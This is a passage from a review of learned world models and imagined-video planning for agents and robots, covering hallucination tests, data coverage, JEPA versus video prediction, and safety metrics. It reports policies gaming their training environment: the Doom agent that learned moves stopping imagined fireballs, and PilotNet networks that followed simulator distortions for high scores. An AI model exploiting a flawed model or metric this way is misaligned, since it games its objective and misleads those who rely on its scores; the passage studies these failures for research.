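| Action-ignoring | Dynamics network | An arm moves left whether the command is left or right | Swap the actions between clips and see whether the error grows by at least 10% |
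| Scene-diverging | Repeated prediction in a rollout | A Pong ball jumps back into play after a point | Check whether the rollout beats a copy of the last real frame |

The tests are useful because each failure needs a different repair.

### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang also propose three signals that an agent could calculate while it runs, without knowing the right answer.

The *round-trip residual* is meant for perceptual failures. The decoder turns the predicted code into a picture, the encoder turns the picture back into a code, and the signal is the distance between the two codes:

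residual = ‖code − Encode(Decode(code))‖.

If the predicted code stands for a scene that the encoder and decoder handle well, it should come back almost unchanged.

*Flow instability* measures how much the estimate of the next frame still changes in the later passes of noise removal. When the past frames and the action clearly determine what comes next, the estimate should settle early. *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions of the same step vary with the starting noise.

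All three signals rise when a lot is happening on screen, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion. A residual of 0.6 would count as 0.5 in a busy scene with a motion of 1.2, but as 2 in a quiet scene with a motion of 0.3.

Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with rollout error on 9,000 unseen clips from the 200 training tasks. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. It would be 1 if clips with stronger warnings always had larger errors, and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

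Part of that 0.80 may come from how error was measured. Each rollout was scored by how much closer it came to the real video than a copy of the last frame did. In a nearly still scene, the copy is hard to beat, so the rollout scores badly. The warning is also strong there, because it is divided by the amount of motion, which is small. Bad scores and strong warnings would then occur together even if the model were no worse than usual.

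Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They measured how often each signal ranked a task with a failure above one without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For diverging scenes, the signals were right 92% to 94% of the time, but the amount of motion alone was right 93% of the time. The signals had a clearer advantage for ignored actions, at 87% to 89% compared with 80% for motion.

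None of this would catch a model that always omits the worker behind the curtain, because an image of an empty aisle is also easy to re-encode.

### Rebalancing the data and adding more

If gaps in the training data cause hallucinations, filling those gaps should reduce them. In MMBench2, the 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7%. Ordinary training picks frames at random, so it very rarely uses the tasks with few frames. Hansen and Wang continued training but picked every task equally often.

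Rebalancing the data for all parts of the model reduced the squared pixel error of its rollouts by roughly 18%. The most convincing result is about ignored actions. Swapping the actions multiplies the prediction error by a ratio that is higher when the model depends more on the action. This ratio rose by 0.02 when only the encoder and decoder received rebalanced data, and by 0.27 when only the dynamics network did. The dynamics network had the same amount of extra training in both cases, so the choice of data must account for most of the difference.

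The researchers ran a harder test on the ten tasks they had held out. For each task, they collected 50 new episodes in several ways, continued training the model, and let it plan. They did the same for ten familiar tasks. The planner looked 32 steps ahead and replanned every 16 steps. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Score on new tasks | Score on familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
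| No model, random actions only | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| No new data | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All of these together | 0.390 | 0.308 |

"Curiosity" uses a warning signal, the round-trip residual, to choose what to record. The planner imagines many action sequences, picks the one with the highest residual, and runs it in the simulator, so the method needs no skilled player. Fifty episodes collected this way raised the score on new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325, about 90% of what expert or human data achieved.

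Some of the new data made planning worse. Training on episodes in which the agent did nothing improved the model's rollouts of new tasks, which went from far worse than a copy of the last frame to slightly better than one. But the model's planning score fell to 0.163. One likely reason is that these episodes show what a place looks like but not what an action does there.

The small differences in the table are weak evidence because each score is based on three episodes per task. On familiar tasks, training on all the data together gave a worse score than training on the episodes of doing nothing, which is hard to explain except by chance or some quirk of the training. More importantly, no score reached 0.4, even on tasks from the original training set, so coverage can't be the only thing holding these agents back. The planner may also limit them, since it tried only 32 candidates in each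 of three rounds, far fewer than PlaNet.

### Teaching a model what failure looks like

People mostly record robots succeeding, so robot recordings contain few examples of failure. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained world models on simulated grasps, about half of which failed. The best model's predictions of where the object would go were only 10.4% more accurate than a copy of the first frame, and two models did worse than the copy. The models tended to show the object staying in place, even when the gripper had knocked it over.

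Zhao and colleagues shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps in a simulator and recorded over 62,000 results. They then measured the effects of the data and the training objective separately. Training Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano on the new data with the original objective reduced the error in the object's motion by 25%. Giving more weight to the object and the points of contact in the objective reduced the remaining error by about 4%.

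That is good evidence that data matters, at least for this model. But the same data increased the error of another model, DreamDojo, by 23%, although its predictions of the gripper improved. The mix of data also involves a trade-off. Replacing half of the successful grasps with failures in which the gripper closed without securing the object made predictions of such failures 18% more accurate but predictions of successful holding 3% less accurate.

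A short proof in *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why successful recordings are not enough. Suppose that the robot always took the same action in a given situation. Take any model f(situation, action) that fits the recordings, and write π(situation) for the action the robot took. Now define a second model,

h(situation) = f(situation, π(situation)).

It gives the same answer as f for everything in the recordings, so it fits them equally well, even though it ignores the action. The proof shows only that the data doesn't rule out such a model, not that training will produce one.

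Their remedy is to replay a successful demonstration up to some point, change the action, and record what happens. They compared 140 failures of this kind with 140 ordinary failures from a robot's own attempts, using the same successful examples and amount of training. The average value the model gave to successful actions exceeded the average it gave to failing ones by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and by 0.014 with the ordinary failures. The test favoured the altered demonstrations, because the test failures were produced the same way, but the difference is large. *WorldGuide* (2026) adds failures from half-trained policies, which are often near misses and so show more precisely where success ends.

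In Xu and colleagues' longer training runs, the share of failing action sequences that the model rated above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. In the main run, however, the share of successful sequences that it wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Although the model recognised failures better, the robot's success rate across four groups of tasks hardly changed, at 96.6% compared with 96.8%.

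### Coverage, objective or architecture

Hansen and Wang call hallucination "first and foremost, a data-coverage problem". Their experiments show that changing the data changes how much a model hallucinates. But they kept almost the same network design throughout, so they can't show that changing the design would have helped less than changing the data.

Their comparison of encoders does support them. When their own encoder and decoder reconstructed frames from new tasks, the squared error was roughly 100 times what it was on familiar tasks. Four encoders that other groups had trained on much larger datasets did about equally well on both. After extra training on the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's encoder did almost as well on them as it had on familiar ones.

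The number of training frames per task predicted which tasks would go wrong barely better than guessing (60% for ignored actions and 53% for diverging scenes). Distance from the nearest training examples did better, at 81% and 73%. "Coverage" therefore has to mean something more specific than the amount of data, such as whether the recordings show different actions in the same situation. Unless researchers define it in advance, they can blame any failure on a gap in coverage, and the claim that such gaps cause failures cannot be tested.

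A rival explanation is that the training objective causes hallucinations. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) compared models that predict pixels with models that predict learned features of the video. The feature models could tell possible from impossible events, even after training on only a week of video, while the pixel models performed closer to chance. This advantage may be limited to simple scenes, since both kinds of model struggled with the more complex scenes in *IntPhys 2* (2025).

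Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, changed the training data for a feature model instead. They used video from cameras worn by three young children, hoping the model would learn more from everyday experience than from internet clips. Performance did not improve significantly. They suggest that changing visual data may not be enough, but the children's video amounted to only 0.01% of the data leading models use, so the result is weak evidence against coverage as an explanation for hallucination.

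The case for architecture as a cause is stronger. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly, but a test of how it extrapolated showed little sign of Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that limiting such a network to the last few positions changed what it learned. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse through all the earlier points and continued the curve, but with a short one, it computed the force and used it to calculate the next position. These networks predicted coordinates, not video, but the 2026 experiment changed the network's design, which Hansen and Wang's did not.

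Li and colleagues' lamp experiment allows a rougher comparison. Five of their models compress time fourfold, while the sixth, SANA-Video 2.0, compresses it eightfold. SANA-Video 2.0 had by far the largest errors and was the only model that failed to reproduce the longer period of wide swings. All six were trained on the same lamp clips, but their earlier training differed.

Zidan and colleagues also raise the possibility that watching video will never be enough, and that a world model needs either built-in physics or a chance to act for itself. Xu and colleagues' results partly support the need for action, since seeing different actions tried from the same point helped. But the model does not have to act for itself, because someone else can try those actions and record them.

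These explanations are compatible, because a network's design affects how large a gap in the data it can bridge. There may also be several causes at once, as *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) suggests for language models. Improving coverage seems the best place for developers to start, since they can add recordings without designing a new network, and in Zhao and colleagues' comparison the data helped far more than the new objective. It is much less clear that poor coverage is the main cause in large models on real robots. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they tested only simulated tasks and a fairly small model.

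### A planner can leave the data behind

Even recordings with good coverage may leave out actions that a planner proposes. Suppose no robot in the recordings ever drove quickly through a plastic curtain. If the model copies the nearest case, perhaps an open aisle, it will predict a fast and harmless trip. The planner will prefer that plan because it is fast, even though the recordings don't cover it. Under the exploitability theorem, a model can rank a worse plan above a better one in this way even when its average error is small.

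Hansen and Wang's curiosity planner shows that a planner can find these regions when it is designed to search for them. An ordinary planner can also end up there through model exploitation.

The obvious fix is to record what really happens in the cases the model predicts badly, then train it again with those recordings. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real robot would have to carry out the plans its model predicts worst, possibly near people. Xu and colleagues recorded deliberate failures on a real robot arm, but the arm's main task was to move a cup.

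## Trials of agents that plan with imagined video

When a planner goes beyond its model's training data, a wrong prediction does harm only if the agent acts on it, which closed-loop tests can show. In trials so far, imagined video seems to help agents explore and navigate, but to help much less when they have to handle objects. Agents that can choose when to consult a simulator often do worse with one than without.

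### Propose, imagine and revise

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 image and video generators on four simulated tasks. In the first (551 episodes), the agent has to name an object that is half hidden or visible only from an awkward angle, and it can move to get a better view. In the second (144 episodes), it has to find the spot shown in a photograph. In the third, it explores a home to answer one of 184 questions. The fourth consists of four robot-arm tasks with 50 attempts each.

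The agent uses the same loop in every task. It proposes a few plans, usually with a vision-language model. Software translates each plan into an input the generator accepts, such as a sentence, a camera path or motor commands, and the generator produces video of the predicted result. The agent then scores the predicted views and picks a plan or revises it. In the navigation task, it carries out only the first part of the plan before starting again from the new view.

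Some of the generators had extra training on recordings that paired actions with camera images. The table gives the best results from the main comparison, with a vision-language model proposing the plans.

| Task | No world model | Best generator as released | Best after action training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 50.3% | 64.8% (Runway Gen4) | 62.6% (Wan2.1) |
| Finding the spot in a photograph | 35.4% | 43.1% (Wan2.2) | 46.5% (Wan2.2) |
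| Answering questions (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 (Wan2.2) | 48.6 (LTX-Video) |
| Using a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% (two models) | 46.5% (SVD) |

The best model added 16 successes in 144 navigation attempts, but only four in 200 attempts with the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues think the gain was smaller with the arm because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

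Imagination helped more when the original plans were poor. Wan2.1 raised navigation success from 2% to 23% when a simple rule proposed the plans, and SVD raised success from 24% to 45% with a trained arm controller. Even so, both agents were at best slightly better than the vision-language model was without imagination.

In these comparisons, the agent with a world model also gets a chance to reconsider its plan, so any gain could come from the world model or from the second look. The robot-arm results provide a rough check. Reconsidering with the generators as released gained nothing there, so a second look alone is probably not enough to improve results.

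In the recognition and question-answering tasks, the agent also uses generated views as evidence about things it can't see. This often works because most rooms are fairly typical. But the generator can only produce a likely view of, for example, the far side of a cupboard, and that view may be wrong.

### Looks, action data and extra computation

Zhang and colleagues rated how good the videos looked with two programs trained to match human taste. These ratings were a poor guide to the agent's success, and a better one was what they call controllability, which they measured by comparing the predicted view with the one the action produced. Accurate predictions therefore help more than attractive ones, which a developer who chose a generator for its looks would overlook. In *WorldArena* (2026), Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 similarly had the best visual scores but did less well on measures specific to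 robots.

Increasing the number of action-data training examples from 400 to 80,000 raised recognition from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD. After this training, SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better than the released version of Wan2.1, which has 14 billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more effective than switching to a better generator. However, Runway Gen4 achieved the highest recognition score in their table without such training.

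Extra computation at decision time helped too. When the average number of predictions per episode rose from three to 11, the agent's success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This does not show that heavy search is safe. The optimizer's curse might make extra search lower success, but that was less likely here because 11 predictions per episode is a tiny search compared with PlaNet's, and a vision-language model had already filtered out most silly plans.

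### Agents that choose when to look ahead

In World-in-World, the designers decided when the agent would imagine. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. They tested nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, all released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

Four of the tasks required actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with an arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each turn, the agent could either act or try an action in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

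Even so, average success fell for six of the nine models when they could use the simulator. It rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and stayed the same for one small Qwen model. Llama-4-Maverick had the largest drop, eight points, and used the simulator in almost every episode. GPT-5 used it in 21% of episodes.

The models also answered questions about pictures and could use Wan2.1 to generate imagined views. Five of the nine used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never did. Accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the models rarely used the tool.

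When Qian and colleagues told the agents to simulate before acting, all nine did worse on the action tasks than without a simulator. GPT-4o-mini fell from 27% to 4%, and GPT-5 from 47% to 38%, but GPT-5 improved from 77% to 91% on the frozen lake task.

The test's rules may explain part of the overall fall. Each episode was limited to 15 turns, and in the published procedure a simulation uses a turn, just as a real action does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 steps per episode, which left about two real moves. An agent with so few moves would often fail even if it understood every simulation perfectly.

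However, the agents also made mistakes of their own. Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand, then used GPT-4o to classify the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched theirs in 82% of the 60 cases. Agents often got stuck in loops, kept planning without making progress, or misread what the simulation showed. In the picture questions, they often gave the generator a vague request and got back an ambiguous image, which confused them further.

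Agents also tended to simulate only their first guess. If that guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it, making the agent more confident in its mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival guesses and comparing each with what the agent has observed. This seems sensible, though it works only if one of the guesses is correct.

Episodes with more simulations had lower success rates. The simulations may not have caused this, because agents probably call the simulator more often when a task is hard.

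### Wrong predictions, wrong questions and wrong judgements

Suppose the robot in the aisle hits the worker behind the curtain. Its model may have predicted wrongly and left her out of the rollouts. Or the model may have represented her correctly, but the planner tested only plans that went through the curtain, none of which was safe. Or a rollout may have shown the collision, but the agent misjudged it and chose that plan because it ended closer to the dock.

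A better video model would prevent only the failures caused by wrong predictions. In Qian and colleagues' action tasks, the simulator was exact, so the agents' failures must have come from their questions, their judgements or the limit on turns.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated the causes further. The researchers used Cosmos Policy, a model that generates a sequence of robot actions together with a picture of the expected result. At each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks, they drew 16 candidate sequences and ran them all from the same starting point. Cosmos Policy then continued each attempt until the task succeeded or time ran out.

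Every candidate led to success at 32 of these moments and to failure at ten, so the choice mattered only at the other six. Choosing at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing perfectly 79.2%.

Three scoring methods did no better than chance: the model's own estimate of future reward, the similarity of the predicted picture to the current one, and a vision-language model's judgement of progress. They picked a successful candidate 66.7% to 68.8% of the time. At the six moments when the choice mattered, the reward estimate and the vision-language model never picked a successful candidate, and the similarity score did so once. Random choice would also have succeeded about once, so six moments are too few to show that the scores are worse than guessing.

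A second test covered 64 moments, including some late in the tasks. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, choosing perfectly 59.4%, and choosing with the best scoring method 51.6%. Yuan and colleagues also tried 17 scoring methods on 24 tasks, with four candidates per decision. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for an agent that used only one candidate.

At the ten hopeless moments, none of the planner's candidate actions would have worked, so no judge could have chosen a good one. Drawing candidates that were further apart did not help, because different arm movements often led to the same outcome. At the six mixed moments, it is unclear whether the predicted images failed to show the important difference or the judges overlooked it. To find out, researchers would have to compare each predicted image with what the camera recorded after the same actions.

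### Should a planner predict pictures at all?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and his colleagues think planning agents should predict abstract states instead of pixels. In 2022 he proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, the design behind the V-JEPA models. An encoder summarises each scene, and a second network learns to predict the summary of what comes next. Much of a video is unpredictable and irrelevant to planning, like the exact way a curtain sways. A model that must reproduce every pixel spends capacity on these details, while a JEPA model can leave them out.

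An encoder could omit so much that every scene gets the same summary, which would make prediction trivially easy. This failure is called *representation collapse*. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes JEPA models as more resistant to it than earlier methods, but not immune. A smaller omission, such as a summary that leaves out only a worker, would be harder to notice.

The best-known evidence for abstract prediction comes from *V-JEPA 2*. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled real arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. In one of them, the researchers compared it with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, which they had trained on the same robot recordings.

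| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

Each figure comes from about ten attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC's greater speed also let it consider ten times as many candidates as Cosmos. That is an advantage for a working robot, but the comparison does not settle which model predicts better. The planner compared Cosmos's compressed codes with the code of a goal picture, so Cosmos did not have to produce finished pictures. The two models therefore differ in what information their codes preserve, as well as in size, speed and earlier training.

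V-JEPA 2-AC also needed help from the researchers, who gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one for the pick-and-place tasks. They tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way a command will move the robot.

### Larger models and closer comparisons

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures and trained much larger models on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Their largest model, with eight billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% to lift one and 27% to pick one up and place it. The four-billion-parameter model succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%, respectively.

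Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions without planning in a world model. It succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place attempts but only 5% of the grasps and none of the lifts. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because π0.5 received its goals in words and was trained differently.

Robots using models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while those using smaller models often opened it and dropped the object. But when the arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones if both had been trained on rollouts of only two steps. The larger models did better than the smaller ones after Zholus and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and used sharper images.

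Other changes to the predictor have produced large gains. In simulated arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *D-JEPA* (2026), which adjusts a model's predictions to the decisions they have to support, raised success on two tasks with a real arm from 64% to 81% with the same planner.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) acknowledges that an agent using abstract predictions can still rank plans in the wrong order. Its improved model was better at controlling two simulated bodies but worse at controlling a third.

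Three comparisons from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of what the model predicts. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) used a point moving on a plane and changed only the prediction target. When the goal was 25 steps away, the model that predicted raw observations did much worse than the one that predicted summaries. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the observations with irrelevant noise, the situation where LeCun's argument should work best.

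*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing encoders, each paired with the same small predictor and planner, on opening a drawer or closing a door in a simulator. The planner succeeded almost every time with the two V-JEPA encoders but failed most episodes with VideoMAEv2, which had learned by reconstructing pixels. When images were degraded or partly covered, it succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1 and in one with VideoMAEv2.

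This is strong evidence that how an encoder is trained can matter a great deal for planning. It is weaker evidence about video generators, because all four systems planned with summaries instead of generated video. The encoders were also trained on different collections of video. V-JEPA 2.1 was far ahead, but it still failed in more than half of the degraded episodes.

For robots that learn from demonstrations, the two approaches perform more similarly. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) reports 97.3% success on a standard set of simulated tasks, about the same as larger systems built on video generators. On a version with altered scenes, its policy scored 79.3%, well above one of those systems but below another, ImageWAM.

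### The case for futures that people can see

Defenders of video prediction reply that people can inspect a picture but not a JEPA model's summaries. Wang and colleagues point out in *From Generation to Simulation* that ordinary software can't interpret the summaries either. For example, a simple collision checker needs to know where the objects are, and it couldn't read that from the summaries.

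Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video, but the predictions cover only one frame in four, so the decoder fills in the motion between them. If the video shows a hand moving clear of the gripper, that movement may come from the decoder and not from the model that chose the action. The video is useful for spotting large errors but is poor evidence that a plan is safe.

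An engineer also cannot assume that two scenes with similar summaries are equally safe. When Alrasheed and colleagues covered parts of video clips, the summaries from one encoder, VideoPrism, barely changed, but a classifier using those summaries recognised the action in only 2.7% of the clips. With V-JEPA 2.1, the summaries changed more, but the classifier was right 46.1% of the time.

Video generators can learn from the huge supply of internet video, but so can V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of it. The practical advantage of generators is that many companies already make them, and World-in-World could use a new one just by sending it a sentence.

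The third reply is that other models can judge a future shown as video. This lets a person state a goal in words, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA need a picture of the finished task. A picture of a cup on a shelf can't easily express "and don't touch anyone on the way". Yuan and colleagues' results weaken this reply for now, since their judges did little or no better than random choice.

Abstract prediction currently looks better for choosing arm movements quickly, and visible prediction for oversight. None of these trials has compared the two on a real robot with the same data, computation and planner. A developer could also use both, choosing the plan with a fast abstract model and checking it with a video model trained on different recordings.

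### What success rates leave out

The main tables in World-in-World show whether the agent succeeded and how far it travelled, but not collisions, near misses or damage. Two robots that each finished 90 deliveries out of 100 would have the same success rate, even if one failed the remaining ten by stopping to wait for help and the other by running into people.

A successful attempt can also be dangerous. The robot in the aisle completes its task if it reaches its dock, even if it brushes past the worker on the way. World-in-World also uses a score that gives less credit for a success when the route is longer than necessary. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the robot travels 12 metres to keep away from someone, it gets 10/12, or 83%, of the credit. A developer who selected models by this score could favour the ones that pass closest to people.

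The planners' own scores have a similar gap. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA compare only the predicted final state with the goal picture, so a plan that hits someone on the way scores no worse if that person is out of the picture by the end. One driving example in *D-JEPA* suggests a better measure, as it shows the chosen path keeping more clearance from traffic.

Irreversible mistakes are especially easy to miss. Qian and colleagues open their study with an agent trapped in a room that must choose between breaking down a door and crawling into a vent. A simulator can restore the room after a bad choice. Yuan and colleagues used this ability to try all 16 candidates from the same moment, which would be impossible if one of them broke a real glass or injured a real person. Larger RoboJEPA models recovered from mistakes more reliably, which raises their success rate, but they can't recover from a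 mistake that is irreversible.

Small trials also provide little evidence about rare accidents. If a robot has no accidents in ten attempts, its true accident rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 accident-free attempts, the upper limit falls to about 1.5%. At that rate, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would average more than one accident a day.

Testers could record how close the robot came to people, the force of any contact, and whether someone could undo the result. It would also help to save the rollouts behind each action. After an accident, investigators could then check whether the model had failed to predict it or the agent had chosen the plan even though the rollouts showed the accident.

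## Experiments that train agents inside a learned world

Unlike a planner, a policy that trains in imagination gets no new camera images to correct it. The same world model error may recur in thousands of rollouts, and whenever it raises the policy's score, training makes the behaviour that led to it more likely.

### Doom and the missing fireballs

The clearest demonstration is still the Doom agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). The agent stands at one end of a room while monsters at the other end shoot fireballs at it. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

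The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They used these recordings to train an encoder, which compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and a prediction network, which forecasts what comes next and whether the agent will die. They then trained a tiny policy with 1,088 parameters entirely on these predictions, using an evolutionary search that tried many versions of the policy and favoured the ones that survived longest.

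In early experiments, the search found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither works in the real game. The policy's inputs included the prediction network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The search could therefore look for moves that steered that memory towards a future without fireballs. In the words of *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

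To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable. Their network outputs probabilities for several kinds of next frame, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice between them is. At 1 the network uses its own probabilities, below 1 it favors the most likely frame more strongly, and above 1 it picks unlikely frames more often. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures, then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

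| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. The policy trained in the harder imagined game, at a temperature of 1.15, scored higher in the real game than in training.

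Randomness helped because a trick like putting out a fireball depends on the model responding to certain moves the same way each time. If the next frame is partly random, the trick works only sometimes, and dodging becomes the better strategy. Too much randomness makes the imagined game so hard that the policy learns little, although the policy trained at 1.30 had more consistent scores in the real game than the one trained at 1.15 (a spread of 139, compared with 556).

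The largest gap in the table, at temperature 0.10, comes mostly from a learned world without danger rather than from a search that found an exploit. At that temperature, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. A monster is more likely to hold its fire than to shoot at any one step, so a model that almost always picks the most likely frame leaves out the shooting. Any policy, even an untrained one, would score about 2,100 there.

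The remedy is also hard to tune without access to the real environment, because the imagined scores don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it because they could play the real game as often as they liked. Repeated real trials are harder with a robot that can break things.

### A driving network that followed distortions

People can also find a simulator's errors by repeatedly choosing the version of a system that scores best. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this happening with a network that steers a car from camera images. The simulator replayed recordings of real drives rather than using a learned model. When the simulated car left the recorded car's path, software shifted and skewed the images to approximate what the camera would have seen from the new position. The software treated the world as flat, so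 anything that stood up from the road, such as a lamppost, looked distorted.

For years, networks that did better in the simulator also did better on the road. In mid-2019, the average simulated distance between failures kept rising, but the real car became less stable. The first clue was that some networks trained only to stay in their lane were making perfect lane changes in the simulator. The test set accidentally included recordings in which the human driver had changed lanes, and the networks made their lane changes in those recordings.

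The images are undistorted only along the human driver's path. A network that steers to reduce the distortion will therefore follow that path, even across a lane marking, and get an excellent score. The network could learn to do this because its training images had gone through the same software and were paired with the human's path as the right answer. Real roads have no such distortions to follow. Bojarski and colleagues saw the effect even on artificial images of a perfectly flat world, where people could not see any distortion.

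One test measures how much the network copies the human driver's position in the lane. A person drove the same New Jersey highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network then drove in a simulation of each recording. A network that follows the road should take the same line both times, which scores 0%, while one that copies the human completely scores 100%. If the human drove one metre to the left and then one metre to the right, and the network drifted half a metre each way, it scores 50%. A network that always drives a little too far left still scores 0%, because the formula subtracts its average position.

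Many networks scored above 50%. Bojarski and colleagues then trained new ones to aim for lane centres marked by hand. Human drivers wander within the lane, so the distortion no longer indicated the correct target. The new networks scored below 5% and drove very well on the road.

The engineers changed PilotNet's data and network design, kept what scored well in the simulator, and realised afterwards that they had been optimising for the simulator score themselves, even though no algorithm had trained PilotNet to raise it. A developer who uses a video model only to choose between 50 finished policies, without training any policy inside it, runs a similar risk.

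### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Training in imagination has become much more capable since 2018. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. An earlier Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it trained for 100 million steps in the game itself. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on recordings instead because running a partly trained robot is often unsafe.

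Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It first learned to predict the game, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy on imagined rollouts. In 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for the best imitation agent based on a vision-language model. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games, or about seven.

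Several design choices limit how much the policy can benefit from errors in the world model. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy, and therefore close to situations that the recordings cover. The policy learned to imitate from sequences in which players completed a task, but the world model learned from an ordinary mix of play, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model trained mostly on successes would tend to predict success. The world model also gets no information about the agent's task. Otherwise it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, and predict one for an agent that had done nothing to find it.

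Hafner and colleagues tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the large version of a rival model, Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent trained to build in such a model could learn to place a few blocks and rely on the model to add the rest.

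Dreamer 4's model works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Robots that practise in generated video

Hou and colleagues describe a similar shift in robotics, from using world models to check or rank a robot's actions to training robots inside them. In *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made existing video generators respond to an agent's actions by adding a small module and giving the moving parts of the picture extra weight in training.

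The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It first learns by imitating people who steer the robot by hand. Then it practises in the video model, often using GRPO. The policy attempts the task several times from the same starting picture, and a judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the rest less likely.

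If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. If the world model hallucinated that success, everything the policy learns from the group pushes it in the wrong direction.

Even so, the results on real robots are good. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for two kinds of robot arm. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy to put a cup on a plate and another to push a cube into a dustpan. The hardest task in *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) was packaging a phone in four stages. The "Before" results in the table are for policies trained by imitation alone.

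| Robot task | Before | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, Franka arm (Jiang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 80.0% |
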